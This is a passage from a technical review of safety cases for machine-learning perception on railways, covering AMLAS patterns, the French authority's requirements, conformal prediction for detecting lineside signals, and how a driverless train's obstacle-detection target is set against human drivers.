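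Borg and colleagues largely agree about the size, concluding that even a very narrow set of operating conditions leads to a considerable safety case. Their results also support the doubt about completeness. The published figures show both the mismatch between the limits of 1 and 3 per cent and the extra misses of the construction worker, but the argument addresses neither, and such problems are harder to notice in a large argument.

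An earlier method built around known weaknesses comes from the car industry, where Burton and colleagues published a GSN argument in 2017 for neural networks that perceive the surroundings of a highly automated car. They focused on "functional insufficiencies", the ways a network can fall short even when nothing in it is broken, and on the evidence that could reduce the resulting risk. Starting from these insufficiencies gives engineers specific weaknesses to look for, which the AMLAS patterns do not.

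There is still a good case for keeping the patterns general. A list of weaknesses can be incomplete too, and Zeller and Schnitzer recommend extending theirs when a new application reveals further concerns. The criticism also applies more to the AMLAS patterns than to the guidance around them, which discusses overfitting, poor labels, unbalanced data and other familiar problems. And a list of AI weaknesses would not answer some of the hardest questions. Paterson and colleagues report that when another team applied AMLAS to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, the main difficulty was in the first two stages, where doctors, developers and safety engineers had to work out what an unsafe treatment was.

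AMLAS ties every requirement on the model to a hazard of the whole system. A railway authority needs that connection because it approves whole vehicles. The patterns are much less helpful for choosing the numbers in those requirements. Paterson and colleagues' open questions include how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data requirements on safety grounds. The SMIRK team had no answer to the first question, so it borrowed its figure of 93 per cent.

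### The 2026 templates

A newer and still more general proposal, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), offers reusable templates aimed mainly at generative AI and the most capable general models. AMLAS follows a component through its development, whereas this paper classifies the building blocks of an argument. Claims may assert a property, set a constraint or concern a capability. The paper also lists five types of argument, including comparison with an existing system and reasoning from risk, and seven families of evidence, from experiments and expert opinion to formal methods and field data. The categories may overlap, and engineers can combine these building blocks freely.

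Lee and colleagues designed the templates for systems whose abilities emerge only after training, whose answers often have no agreed standard of correctness, and whose supplier may change the model without the user's consent. An obstacle detector has few of these problems. Somebody can usually find out whether there was a person on the track, and the manufacturer can freeze the network before the authority assesses it. AMLAS therefore suits such a component better than the templates do. The comparative argument could still help a railway show that its detector is at least as good as a driver, if the railway can find reliable figures for the driver.

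## Reading lineside signals: the French safety authority's questions and a statistical answer

AMLAS gives a manufacturer a structure for its argument, but an authority still has to decide whether to accept the evidence. The French safety authority, EPSF, has published the questions it thinks an applicant would have to answer. One recurring example is a driverless train whose camera reads lineside signals, the coloured lights beside the track that show whether to proceed, slow down or stop.

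On high-speed lines, instructions appear in the cab, where both the driver and an automatic system can use them. Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals*, explain that equipping the whole network this way would cost too much. The French state railway, SNCF, is therefore working on trains that read the existing signals. Thibault, Mostacchi and colleagues (2026), in *Yard to station automatic movement system analysis*, describe a design for moving trains between depot and station without a driver. The design includes a signal-detection subsystem, which the team plans to study in simulation.

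### The authority's questions

Boucault and colleagues presented EPSF's questions at a conference in Seville in October 2022. A year later the authority expanded them in a non-binding position note, *Artificial intelligence* (EPSF, 2023). EPSF says at the start that it has no expertise in machine learning and wants to open a discussion between railway and machine-learning specialists.

EPSF distinguishes a learned component that acts from one that advises. A component acts if no person routinely checks its output before the train responds. This includes a network that only outputs "red" or "green" to conventional software, even though that software decides whether to brake. If the component advises, a person decides, and EPSF wants that person to understand the output, have other ways to confirm or reject it, and get reminders that the system can be wrong.

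The same network can either advise a driver or act on its own. Andéol and colleagues propose signal recognition as an aid for drivers on secondary lines, so it would only advise. On a driverless train it would act on the signals itself and would have to meet much stricter requirements.

For a component that acts, EPSF refers to the limits in the EU's common safety method. If a failure could directly cause a catastrophic accident, its probability should be no more than 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a critical accident, which is one level less severe, the limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour. An applicant may use a less strict limit if it can show that the country's railway will stay as safe as it is now.

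EPSF sees three challenges. The component must be certifiable, so that the maker can include it in the safety demonstration for the whole train. It must be auditable, so that people can examine its output critically, and reproducible, so that investigators can repeat what it did. From these the authority derives four requirements, each with questions that it leaves open:

| Requirement | Open questions |
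|---|---|
| 1. The maker can demonstrate an accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use | Do the training data represent the real railway? Does the model suit the task? Did training reach the optimum, and does anyone need to prove that? How many tests are enough? Are the programming languages robust? Does the hardware need protection, such as three computers that vote? Can anyone check during operation that the component is being used appropriately? |
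| 2. Monitoring keeps the accuracy at that level over time | How should the operator monitor the sensors and their surroundings? Can anyone track changes in the real world continuously? Should the certification come up for periodic review? |
| 3. After an incident, investigators can reproduce what the component did | Is it necessary, and sufficient, to freeze the network before it enters service? Which data should the train record? How can it store them securely? |
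| 4. People have the skills and tools to judge the output | What training do they need? Can the component itself reliably recognise unsuitable conditions? Do people need tools that are independent of it? |

EPSF counts an output as accurate only if it is correct and arrives in time to be useful. A network that recognises a red signal after the train has passed it is therefore inaccurate, however well it scores on still photographs.

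The third and fourth requirements come from the way railways learn from accidents. French operators report more than 20,000 safety events to EPSF each year, and investigators look for the root causes. To replay an event, they need the neural network as it was at the time and the data it received. The maker must decide whether to record raw camera images or images that other software has processed. Raw images let investigators also check the processing, but they take up more storage space.

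EPSF also asks for auditability, because replaying an error does not explain it. The time available to find an explanation varies. A specialist team investigating an accident can spend months and bring in outside experts, but immediately after the accident somebody has to judge whether the neural network may be at fault and whether to stop all the other trains that use it. An operator who receives advice from a network may have only moments.

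### Three sources of learning error

Boucault and colleagues explain learning errors with a diagram. Each possible camera image is a point on a plane, and a boundary separates the images that show a "proceed" signal from all the others. Nobody knows exactly where this boundary runs. The network has a boundary of its own, which can be wrong for three reasons:

- **Choice of model.** The type of network may be unable to reproduce the true boundary, even with the best possible parameters.
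- **Unrepresentative data.** The training images may leave out situations that occur on the railway, such as a signal half hidden by snow.
- **Imperfect training.** Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the errors. With a deep network it can end at a local minimum, where small adjustments bring no further improvement although better parameters exist elsewhere.

This is a helpful way to divide up the work, but a test measures only the combined effect of these errors. A poor model or poor training will usually show up as mistakes on the test images. Unrepresentative data may not, because the test images often come from the same recordings as the training images and have the same gaps. For example, if none of the recordings include snow, the network can pass every test and still fail when it snows.

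This suggests that, on EPSF's question of whether the maker must prove that training reached the optimum, the answer is probably no. If two networks make equally few dangerous errors on the real railway, they are equally safe, even if one of them could have been trained better.

Whether the model suits the task is a harder question. Boucault and colleagues want to know whether the network relies on the right features of the image. One of their slides shows a husky and a wolf, presumably a reference to a well-known experiment in which a classifier told the two apart by the snow in the background. A signal reader could take a similar shortcut, for instance if most of the red signals in its training data stood at station platforms.

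### Why the accuracy figure needs the train's reaction

EPSF asks for an accuracy level for each output because errors differ in their consequences. In its obstacle example, mistaking a person for smoke makes the train speed up. The same applies to signals. Suppose two networks each read 10,000 signals, 9,000 green and 1,000 red. Network A's only mistakes are reading 100 green signals as red, and network B's only mistakes are reading ten red signals as green. B is more accurate, at 99.9 per cent against A's 99 per cent, but it sends ten trains past a red signal, whereas A causes 100 unnecessary stops.

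The consequences of missing a signal entirely also depend on the rest of the system, so the same network with the same miss rate could be acceptable in one train and dangerous in another. If the train carries a map of all the signals, it can brake when it reaches a mapped position and the camera has reported nothing, and the miss causes a delay. Without a map, the system cannot detect the miss, and the train carries on.

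### How conformal prediction works

Boucault and colleagues doubt that anyone can currently prove the accuracy of a learned component formally, so they assume that the safety demonstration will be partly statistical. Conformal prediction is one candidate for the statistical part. It replaces a network's single answer with a range or set of answers that contains the truth with a chosen probability. It works with any network without retraining.

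Two railway papers applied it to French signals in 2023. Andéol, Fel, de Grancey and Mossina wrote them while working at SNCF, the electronics company Thales and research institutes in Toulouse. EPSF's position note thanks several members of the DEEL research project, including de Grancey.

The papers deal with finding the signal in the image, which is the first step in reading it. The detector draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around each signal it finds. Other software then determines what the signal shows. If the box cuts off part of the signal, that software may miss the lit lamp, so the aim is to enlarge the box until it very probably contains the whole signal.

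The simplest version comes from the second paper, Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*. It has four steps:

1. Set aside a calibration set of images that the detector did not see in training, with the true position of each signal marked by hand.
2. Run the detector and compare each predicted box with the true one. The error score is the largest distance, in pixels, by which the true box extends beyond the predicted box on any side.
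3. Choose an acceptable error rate α. Sort the *n* scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q*.
4. In service, extend every predicted box by *q* pixels on all four sides.

Suppose the detector places a box from 600 to 620 pixels across the image and from 300 to 350 pixels down. The true box runs from 598 to 621 across and from 297 to 352 down. It extends beyond the prediction by 2 pixels on the left, 1 on the right, 3 at the top and 2 at the bottom, so the score is 3.

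Now suppose there are 19 calibration signals with these scores, already sorted:

−1, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9, 14

A score of −1 means that the predicted box contained the true one with at least a pixel to spare on every side. For α = 0.1, the position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the eighteenth score is 9, so the margin is 9 pixels on each side. A new box of 16 by 40 pixels grows to 34 by 58, about three times its original area.

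The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new signal is drawn in the same way as the 19 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it is no larger than the eighteenth-smallest old score is at least 18 in 20, or 90 per cent. In symbols, if *Y* is the true box and *C* the enlarged one, P(*Y* lies inside *C*) ≥ 1 − α.

The argument makes no assumption about how the detector works or how good it is. A poor detector has larger errors and gets a wider margin, but the 90 per cent guarantee still holds. Two of EPSF's three sources of error, a badly chosen model and a badly trained one, therefore make the boxes larger without invalidating the guarantee. The third source, unrepresentative data, can still invalidate it, because the calibration data have to represent the railway even though the training data no longer do.

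### The French experiments

For the first paper, from January 2023, Andéol and colleagues took 1,395 images from videos filmed from the front of trains on 25 French railway lines, and marked 2,382 signals in them by hand. They used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 for calibration and 395 for testing. The best detector was DiffusionDet, which had been trained on a general collection of photographs and was used to detect road traffic lights.

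They set the error rate α at 0.1 and calculated a separate margin for each side of the box. For the margins to hold on all four sides at once, they allowed each side only a quarter of that error rate. They tried margins of a fixed number of pixels and margins proportional to the size of the box.

| | Detected signals that lay wholly inside the box |
|---|---|
| Original boxes | 10.6% |
| Fixed margin | 92.1% |
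| Proportional margin | 89.4% |
| Target | 90% |

The 10.6 per cent looks worse than it is, because a box that cuts off a single row of pixels counts as a failure. The proportional margin fell just short of its target, which is compatible with the theory because the guarantee concerns the average over many repetitions, and any one test can come out slightly lower. With this margin, nine in ten detected signals were inside a box, and the boxes were still of quite manageable size, at 2.26 times their original area.

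The second paper, from April, used 3,414 images from 41 lines and introduced the single score described above. The earlier method allowed each side a quarter of the error rate, which tended to make the boxes larger than necessary. Andéol and colleagues also retrained two of the detectors on railway images.

The two papers suggest how much a detector's score depends on the images. On the January data, DiffusionDet had an average precision of 0.84, a score from 0 to 1 that combines finding the signals with avoiding false reports. The same pretrained detector scored 0.45 on the April data, under the same rule for what counted as a match. Another detector, DETR, fell from 0.53 to 0.29. Harder scenes or differences in how people marked the signals might explain the drop, but the April paper does not discuss it.

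### Signals that the detector misses

The January guarantee covers only signals that the detector finds. A signal it misses has no box to enlarge, and Andéol and colleagues state that their method cannot deal with such cases. If a detector finds 80 of 100 signals and the enlarged boxes contain 90 per cent of those, 28 signals are still missed or cut off. For a driverless train, the 20 missed signals are probably more dangerous than the 8 that are cut off.

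In April they added a method that counts missed signals. It uses conformal risk control, a generalisation in which the user chooses how to measure the error. Here the error for an image is the share of its signals that do not lie wholly inside the predicted boxes, and the method looks for the smallest margin that keeps the average error below 10 per cent. The formula is

(sum of the errors on the *n* calibration images + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

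where the added 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next image.

The table shows how much the boxes had to grow under each method. The figures are the average square root of the ratio of new area to original area, so a value of 2 corresponds to a box twice as wide and twice as high.

| Detector | Detected signals only | Missed signals included |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, pretrained | 1.35 | impossible |
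| DETR, pretrained | 1.81 | impossible |
| DiffusionDet, pretrained | 1.53 | 3.22 |
| YOLOv5m, retrained on signals | 1.33 | 13.06 |
| DETR, retrained on signals | 1.61 | 3.36 |

The retrained YOLOv5m has the smallest boxes in the first column and by far the largest in the second. It reported few signals but placed them precisely, so it did well only when missed signals were not counted. An authority that saw only the first column would choose the wrong detector. "Impossible" means that no margin was large enough, because the detector found nothing in too many of the images that contained signals.

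Even the second column understates the detectors' errors. A missed signal counts as covered if the box around another signal is enlarged enough to include it. The software that reads the signal then receives a large area containing two signals, one of which the detector missed. Images without signals count as error-free, which lowers the average. In addition, a pretrained detector, set to be very sensitive, selected the images. A signal that this detector could not detect at all would enter the data only if the detector had responded to something else in the same frame.

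Detectors attach a confidence score to each report, and the system ignores reports that score below a chosen threshold. In its 2023 papers, the group fixed this threshold in advance. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method that calibrates the threshold first, so that the number of reports is rarely too small, and then calibrates the margin and a set of possible labels for each object. The group tested the method on 5,000 everyday photographs, using half for calibration and half for testing. With a target of 10 per cent for errors of position and label together, the measured rates were between 8.3 and 10 per cent.

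Lowering the threshold lets more false reports through. With the stricter of two rules for counting reports, the system kept an average of 26 boxes per photograph. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not limit false alarms, and on a driverless train a false red signal means an unnecessary stop. The counting rule also ignores position, so at this step a false report can make up for a missed object. The later step for position catches some of these cases, though an enlarged neighbouring box may again be enough to cover the missed object. Andéol and Masséna have since applied the method to railway signals in *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (2025).

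### How much of the first requirement this meets

EPSF wants a demonstrated accuracy level for each output within a stated scope of use. Conformal prediction provides a figure backed by a proof, which most test reports do not, but that figure is an average. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation*, by Mossina and colleagues (2024), calls this the method's main limitation.

An average over all images can hide dangerously poor results for one group of them. Suppose nine signals in ten appear in daylight, where the boxes contain 97 per cent of them, and the rest appear at night, where the boxes contain only 27 per cent. The average is 0.9 × 97 + 0.1 × 27 = 90 per cent, as promised, but the boxes fail to contain 73 per cent of signals at night. Andéol and colleagues note that a guarantee for each individual image is impossible without further assumptions. A maker could calibrate separately for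 day, night and fog, but would need enough marked images for each condition. Separate calibration would fit EPSF's idea of a stated scope of use.

The average is also taken over all the calibration sets the maker might have collected, but a real train has only one. With 19 calibration signals and a target of 90 per cent, the true coverage typically differs from its average by six or seven percentage points. Collecting more data solves this particular problem, since with 1,000 signals the difference shrinks to about one point.

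More data of the same kind do not help if the railway changes, because the argument about ranks requires the new image to come from the same source as the calibration images. Andéol and colleagues left at least three seconds between the frames they selected in January, and five in April, so that the images would be reasonably independent. They accept that the guarantee will have to be adapted for a moving train, whose camera records a continuous stream of nearly identical frames. EPSF's second requirement raises the same difficulty over a longer period. If the infrastructure manager installs a new type of signal, the margin stays at 9 pixels and the calculation does not show that the 90 per cent no longer applies, so the operator needs separate monitoring.

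The fixed margin also does little to meet the fourth requirement. It is 9 pixels for both clear and foggy images, so it doesn't show that the foggy ones should be trusted less. Andéol and colleagues suggest using other estimates of uncertainty as well, which would widen the margin for doubtful images.

The guarantee in the 2023 papers covers a signal's position, but not its colour or whether the signal applies to the train's own track. On a line with several parallel tracks, a larger box is more likely to include a signal for a neighbouring track.

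The label sets in the 2025 method could help with the colour. If the set for a signal is "red or yellow", the train can obey the more restrictive of the two. Risk control would also allow the maker to count only dangerous errors, those in which the true signal is more restrictive than every label in the set. Reading green as red would then not count, and the result would be close to what EPSF asks for, an error rate that takes account of how the train reacts. The maker would have to decide what the train does when the set is empty. In one of the 2025 tests, with a 20 per cent target, the sets contained an average of 0.67 labels, so roughly a third or more must have been empty. Stopping would be the safe choice, but it would cause considerable delays.

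The largest gap is between the error rate tested and the one required. Suppose a train meets one red signal an hour and nothing else on board would catch a misreading. To stay below 10⁻⁷ critical failures per hour, it can misread at most one red signal in ten million. The French experiments used an error rate of one in ten. The formula allows smaller error rates α, but for one in ten million it gives no finite margin until the calibration set contains 9,999,999 signals. Andéol and colleagues think it unlikely that conformal prediction alone can bring the risk low enough.

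## How good a driverless train's obstacle detector must be

A train passes signals constantly, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour allows it to misread only one red signal in ten million. Obstacles on the track, such as people and fallen trees, are much rarer, so a detector can miss a far larger share of them and stay within the same hourly limit.

The German research project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, did not start from an hourly limit. Its target for a driverless regional train was "overall as good as driver", as Zeller (2025) explained in *safe.trAIn*, a keynote talk. The project turned this into a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 1 per cent. The PFD is the chance that a safety function fails on an occasion when the train needs it. For a detector, each obstacle on the track is such an occasion, so Zeller treats the PFD as one minus recall:

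PFD = 1 − recall = missed obstacles / (reported obstacles + missed obstacles)

A detector that just meets the target misses one obstacle in a hundred. The project planned to measure this rate offline by running the detector on scenarios whose true content the testers know.

### The driver as a reference system

Deutsche Bahn found no reference system for its inspection robot, but an obstacle detector might be compared with train drivers, who do the same job today. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025), of the federal railway authority's German Centre for Rail Traffic Research (DZSF), argue that the EU's common safety method permits this comparison. A reference system must have a record of safe use under similar conditions, as well as similar functions and interfaces. Because these need only be similar, the maker can compare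 individual functions, such as detecting an object, without reproducing everything a driver does.

Tagiew and Balaji report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye for a simple comparison between the two. If a detector's inputs differ from the eye's, its maker has to show at least the same level of safety in another way. The safe.trAIn design combines cameras with lidar, which measures distance by laser, so the comparison with the eye may not cover the whole design.

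Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, reject driverless metros as a reference for most purposes because metros run in a protected environment. That leaves the human driver as the reference, so the comparison needs a figure for how well drivers detect obstacles.

### Where the 1 per cent comes from

Zeller bases the figure on ATO-Risk "and further analysis". ATO-Risk was a study of risk acceptance criteria for automated main-line trains, which Braband and colleagues carried out for the DZSF and published as its report 40/2023. According to Tagiew and Balaji, the report's table of human error probabilities for different cases of obstacle detection comes from human reliability analysis, a theoretical method of estimating how likely a person is to get a task wrong, and not from measurements of drivers. Tagiew and Balaji describe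 this method as the least realistic source of such figures. Safety records are the most realistic, but railway operators rarely publish them.

The study's main results were integrity requirements for individual driving functions. For each function, the researchers graded the typical accident, allowed for anything else that might still prevent it, and read a tolerable hazard rate from a matrix. Thomas and Conrad report that the objectives range from SIL 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. These objectives apply whether the maker builds the function from relays or a neural network.

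None of these objectives is a PFD of 1 per cent, so deriving that figure took a further step. Thomas and Conrad attribute it to "additional considerations" that extend ATO-Risk, but neither they nor Zeller give the calculation. They also classify the argument differently. Zeller presents the target as a comparison with a reference system, whereas Thomas and Conrad list it under explicit risk estimation. For a comparison, an assessor would ask for evidence of how often drivers miss obstacles, and for an explicit estimate, evidence of how often obstacles appear and how bad the collisions are.

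### What is known about drivers

A parallel project aimed to measure drivers' visual performance as a benchmark for the technical system, according to *ATO-Sense*, a summary by the German Aerospace Center (DLR). Tagiew and Balaji describe the project's 711 measurements of 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The drivers travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube, which appeared about 800 metres ahead. The researchers recorded the reaction time and the remaining distance to the cube.

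However, neither the project report nor the cleaned data gives the number of cubes that the drivers missed, which is needed to compare recall. Tagiew and Balaji suggest deriving it from the raw data or running new experiments. Even then, the result would probably overstate how well drivers detect obstacles in normal service. The test drivers knew what to look for, and on one route they met eight cubes in less than half an hour. In normal service, a driver may go for months without seeing anything on the track.

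Drivers appear much less reliable in accident data. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis by Lahneche and colleagues of accidents in an undisclosed European region between January 2022 and January 2024. The estimated share of collisions that drivers can avoid was about 28 per cent in good visibility (95 per cent confidence interval 16 to 40 per cent) and 12 per cent in all conditions. These shares would correspond to failure-on-demand rates of about 72 and 88 per cent, far above 1 per cent.

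Much of the difference probably comes from braking distance rather than inattention. The table shows distances at which people detected objects in German field experiments that Tagiew and Balaji list. The last column adds the highest speed from which a train could stop within that distance, assuming braking at 1 m/s² and no reaction time.

| Object | Distance at detection | Highest speed for stopping in time |
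|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 102 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 88 km/h |
| Person without a safety jacket, by day | 240 m | 79 km/h |
| Person or car, at night | under 60 m | under 39 km/h |

The top claim for a detector was that it reports every obstacle early enough for the train to stop. A driver at 120 km/h falls far short of this, so "as good as the driver" is a weaker claim. A recall of 99 per cent has no clear meaning without a set distance at which a report counts. A detector can reach 99 per cent and still prevent few collisions if reports at 50 metres count as successes, while counting only reports at full braking distance makes the target far stricter than anything drivers achieve. Zeller states only that the project should count hits and misses against the definition of the safety functions.

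Thomas and Conrad mention a third figure, an assumed human error probability of 10⁻³ per hour. They call it simplistic, and it would lead to comparatively strict requirements. They conclude that the industry needs to rethink how it uses the driver as a reference. A German working group is preparing a specification on human performance, DIN SPEC 91516, that may help.

### From misses per obstacle to failures per hour

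Other researchers, including a group in Bremen that studied freight trains, start from an hourly hazard rate. The conversion between the two kinds of target is a multiplication:

hazard rate = rate of demands × PFD

With a PFD of 1 per cent and a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the rate of demands can be at most 10⁻⁷ / 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. The train may meet an obstacle no more than once in 100,000 hours, or about eleven years of continuous running. The limits between the SILs give the following results:

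| Hazard rate, per hour | Position on the SIL scale | With a PFD of 1%, obstacles may appear at most once in |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | upper limit of SIL 1 | 1,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ | between SIL 1 and SIL 2 | 10,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | between SIL 2 and SIL 3 | 100,000 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | between SIL 3 and SIL 4 | 1,000,000 hours |

In an invented example, 100 trains each run 5,000 hours a year, for a total of 500,000 hours. The fleet can meet at most five obstacles a year if its hazard rate is to stay within 10⁻⁷ per hour. If it meets fifty, the rate rises to 10⁻⁶ per hour, although the detectors are the same.

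The product counts missed obstacles, not accidents. To give the accident rate, a full calculation also needs a factor for people who step aside in time, which lowers the rate, and another for correct reports that come too late, which raises it.

The maker can compare the detector with a driver without knowing the rate of demands, such as how often trees fall on the track. On the same line with the same timetable, both meet the same obstacles, so the one that misses the smaller share also has the lower hazard rate. If the detector misses no more than the driver, the comparison shows that its hazard rate is no higher than the one the railway accepts today, but not that the rate is low.

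### Why accuracy per image is something else again

Lefebvre Renard and colleagues compare accuracies of 80 to 99 per cent with hourly hazard rates. Accuracy is the share of images a model gets right, whereas the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the share of obstacles it misses. Multiplying a PFD by the rate at which the train meets obstacles gives a hazard rate, but no fixed factor converts accuracy into a PFD or a hazard rate.

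A detector can classify almost every image correctly and still miss every obstacle. Suppose a camera takes ten images a second and the train meets one obstacle in 10,000 hours, which stays in view for 20 seconds. Of the 360 million images taken in that time, 200 contain the obstacle. A program that always reports a clear track is right about all the others, so its accuracy is 99.99994 per cent, but its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 100 per cent.

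As with the stop signs, it also matters whether the misses are scattered over many images or concentrated on certain obstacles. Suppose a detector misses a person in 20 per cent of images, and the train brakes if the detector reports the person in at least one of ten images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the detector instead misses the same fifth of people in every image, because of their clothing or posture, the PFD is 20 per cent. Real detectors lie somewhere between these extremes, and we can't work out where from the miss rate per image alone.

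### How much testing each target requires

Suppose a detector's true PFD is *p* and the testers confront it with *n* independent obstacles. The chance that it misses none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is below 1 per cent, the testers need enough obstacles that a detector with a PFD of exactly 1 per cent would get through without a miss at most 5 per cent of the time:

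0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That means 299 encounters with no misses. If the detector misses one obstacle, the testers need 473 encounters in total, and if it misses two, they need 628. They should fix the permitted number of misses beforehand, because someone who keeps testing until the result looks good will eventually pass a bad detector. A detector also has to be considerably better than the target to have a fair chance of passing. One with a true PFD of 0.5 per cent has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 299 encounters without a miss, and one with a true PFD of 0.1 per cent has a 74 per cent chance.

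If dangerous failures occur at an hourly rate *h*, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*hT*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *T* ≈ 3/*h*, or about 30 million hours for a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. One train would need 3,400 years to run that long, and the invented fleet of 100 trains would need 60. Europe's Rail's *D38.4* (2026) describes a Dutch trial in which a converted passenger train made 49 runs at GoA 4 between June and September 2025, mostly in daylight and in dry or mildly wet weather. The runs covered about 392 kilometres and took 9 hours and 45 minutes, about one three-millionth of the time needed to test for 10⁻⁷ per hour.

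The two burdens are the same, because a train that meets one obstacle every 100,000 hours meets about 300 in 30 million hours, and the track is empty the rest of the time. Testing per obstacle is faster because testers can place the obstacles themselves. But they must then show that the staged obstacles resemble real ones, and to claim an hourly rate they also need separate evidence of how often real obstacles appear.

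Successive video frames cannot supply the 299 encounters. At ten images a second, one person standing on the track for 30 seconds yields 300 images. A detector that recognises this person in all of them has passed one test, since the clothing, background, weather and light barely change. Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If each encounter contributes *m* images and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same encounter, *n* images are worth

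*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 images per encounter and a correlation of 0.9, 30,000 images count as about 333, barely more than the 300 encounters they came from. Even separate encounters may not be independent if the same three actors walk across the same test track on the same afternoon.

Although 299 is a manageable number, the safe.trAIn project did not plan to collect its evidence on a working railway. Real test runs in normal traffic are possible only to a limited extent and take great effort, according to *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, Siemens Mobility's final report on the project by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß. The project therefore planned to demonstrate safety in a simulated test field, and it did not aim for a complete safety proof.

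### Which driver, and in which conditions

The word "driver" in the target could mean a rested driver in a simulator, an average driver over a whole career, or a driver as reflected in accident records. The simulator volunteers averaged about 33 years old and had seven to ten years of experience. The evidence on detection distances also comes from several countries. The average detection distance for an adult was 323 metres in Russian field experiments and 240 metres in German ones. Tagiew and Balaji warn that such differences may matter legally, because a reference system has to work under similar conditions.

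The word "overall" is also a problem because it lets good results in one condition make up for bad ones in another. Drivers see very little at night, so a detector with infrared cameras could easily beat them then, do worse than them by day, and still match them overall. Deutsche Bahn left open whether its inspection robot could offset results in this way. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set*, on another German project, sets the stricter aim that the system be at least as capable as a driver, including reliable detection under all environmental conditions.

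The average also depends on the test set. Suppose a detector misses 0.5 per cent of obstacles by day and 5 per cent at night. If one test scenario in ten takes place at night, its PFD is 0.95 per cent, which meets the 1 per cent limit. On a line where 40 per cent of obstacles appear at night, its PFD is 2.3 per cent. Applying the limit separately to people by day, people at night, large objects by day and large objects at night would reveal the poor performance at night, but would take four sets of 299 encounters. Rare combinations of conditions are even harder to deal with. Zeller and Schnitzer report that safe.trAIn could not demonstrate that it had dealt with unreliability in such cases.

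### People on the track and public acceptance

The project's first safety objective was to detect heavy obstacles, such as trees, rocks and cars, that could injure passengers in a collision. Its second was to detect people on the track, including workers, trespassers and children. Zeller links only the protection of the train and its passengers to current German operating rules, which require the driver to prevent harm to the train. He says protecting people on the track is probably necessary for public acceptance.

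Including suicides raises the rate of demands on the detector, so the same probability of failure on demand (PFD) gives a higher hazard rate. ATO-Risk, as Thomas and Conrad summarize it, covers people who are *unintentionally* in the train's path or close enough for its suction to endanger them. *RailGoerl24* (Tagiew and Sastuba, 2025) also excludes suicidal intent from the safety consideration. The exclusion doesn't change what the detector must do, because a camera cannot detect intent. However, an analyst who leaves suicides out of the hazard rate should also leave them out of the accident figures for drivers.

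The public may not accept a learned detector even if it is just as safe as a human driver, because it makes different mistakes. It might detect someone in the dark whom no driver would have seen, but miss a worker standing in plain view at noon. Even if the total number of accidents were the same, people would remember the ones that a driver would have avoided. For cars, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving asked that automated systems cause less harm than human drivers.

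A PFD also doesn't account for false alarms. A detector that reports an obstacle in every image has a recall of 100 per cent, but it would prevent the train from ever moving. Thomas and Conrad therefore list avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a separate safety goal.

### SACRED and the view from the cab

Researchers at the University of York are developing SACRED, a seven-step method meant to produce safety metrics for automated railways. Its main test case is an imagined, fully automated version of the Berlin S-Bahn. The York group prefers an operational domain model to an operational design domain (ODD) written for one particular system. The model lists the hazards that any system would meet in a given environment, so hazards cannot be left out to suit the detector.

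As part of this work, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025), in *Insights from Railway Professionals*, interviewed eight current and former British railway professionals about three common assumptions:

- **Car automation carries over to trains.** The interviewees largely disagreed. Drivers have to know the signals, level crossings and station speeds kilometres ahead, and learning a new route takes weeks or months.
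- **Railways are ready for autonomy.** They rejected this too, though they welcomed assistance, especially with reading signs and signals.
- **The railway can quantify safety.** Drivers and route designers judged safety by looking back. A line counts as safe after years with few casualties, and investigators' findings lead to small changes in the rules. Administrative staff tended to see safety as something to strive for, not a level that a railway reaches.

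Hunter and colleagues recruited the interviewees through the train drivers' union ASLEF, and all were drivers or worked closely with them, so their doubts about replacing drivers are not surprising. Their account of how railways judge safety is more useful here. It fits the reference-system principle, which relies on a record of safe use, and it explains why a new detector has so little that could replace such a record. One interviewee also pointed out that closing a railway sends people to their cars, which adds risk that nobody counts. The same applies to a detector that keeps stopping trains.

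The interviews also show how much a railway's safety depends on things outside the cab. In the Stonehaven derailment, a train ran into debris near a drain that did not meet the required design. Hunter and colleagues consider early detection of the debris impractical there, so even a detector with perfect recall might have made no difference.

The York group wants metrics for particular places on particular routes rather than one figure for a whole network. *Milestone Determination for Autonomous Railway Operation* (2025) uses signals as an example. British drivers should be able to see a signal four to eight seconds before passing it, which at 125 mph means 220 to 440 metres. A requirement of this kind sets the detection distance, which the 1 per cent target does not specify. The group tested a detector based on a public railway dataset on photographs of green signals taken from 400 metres,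 and it found none of the signals.

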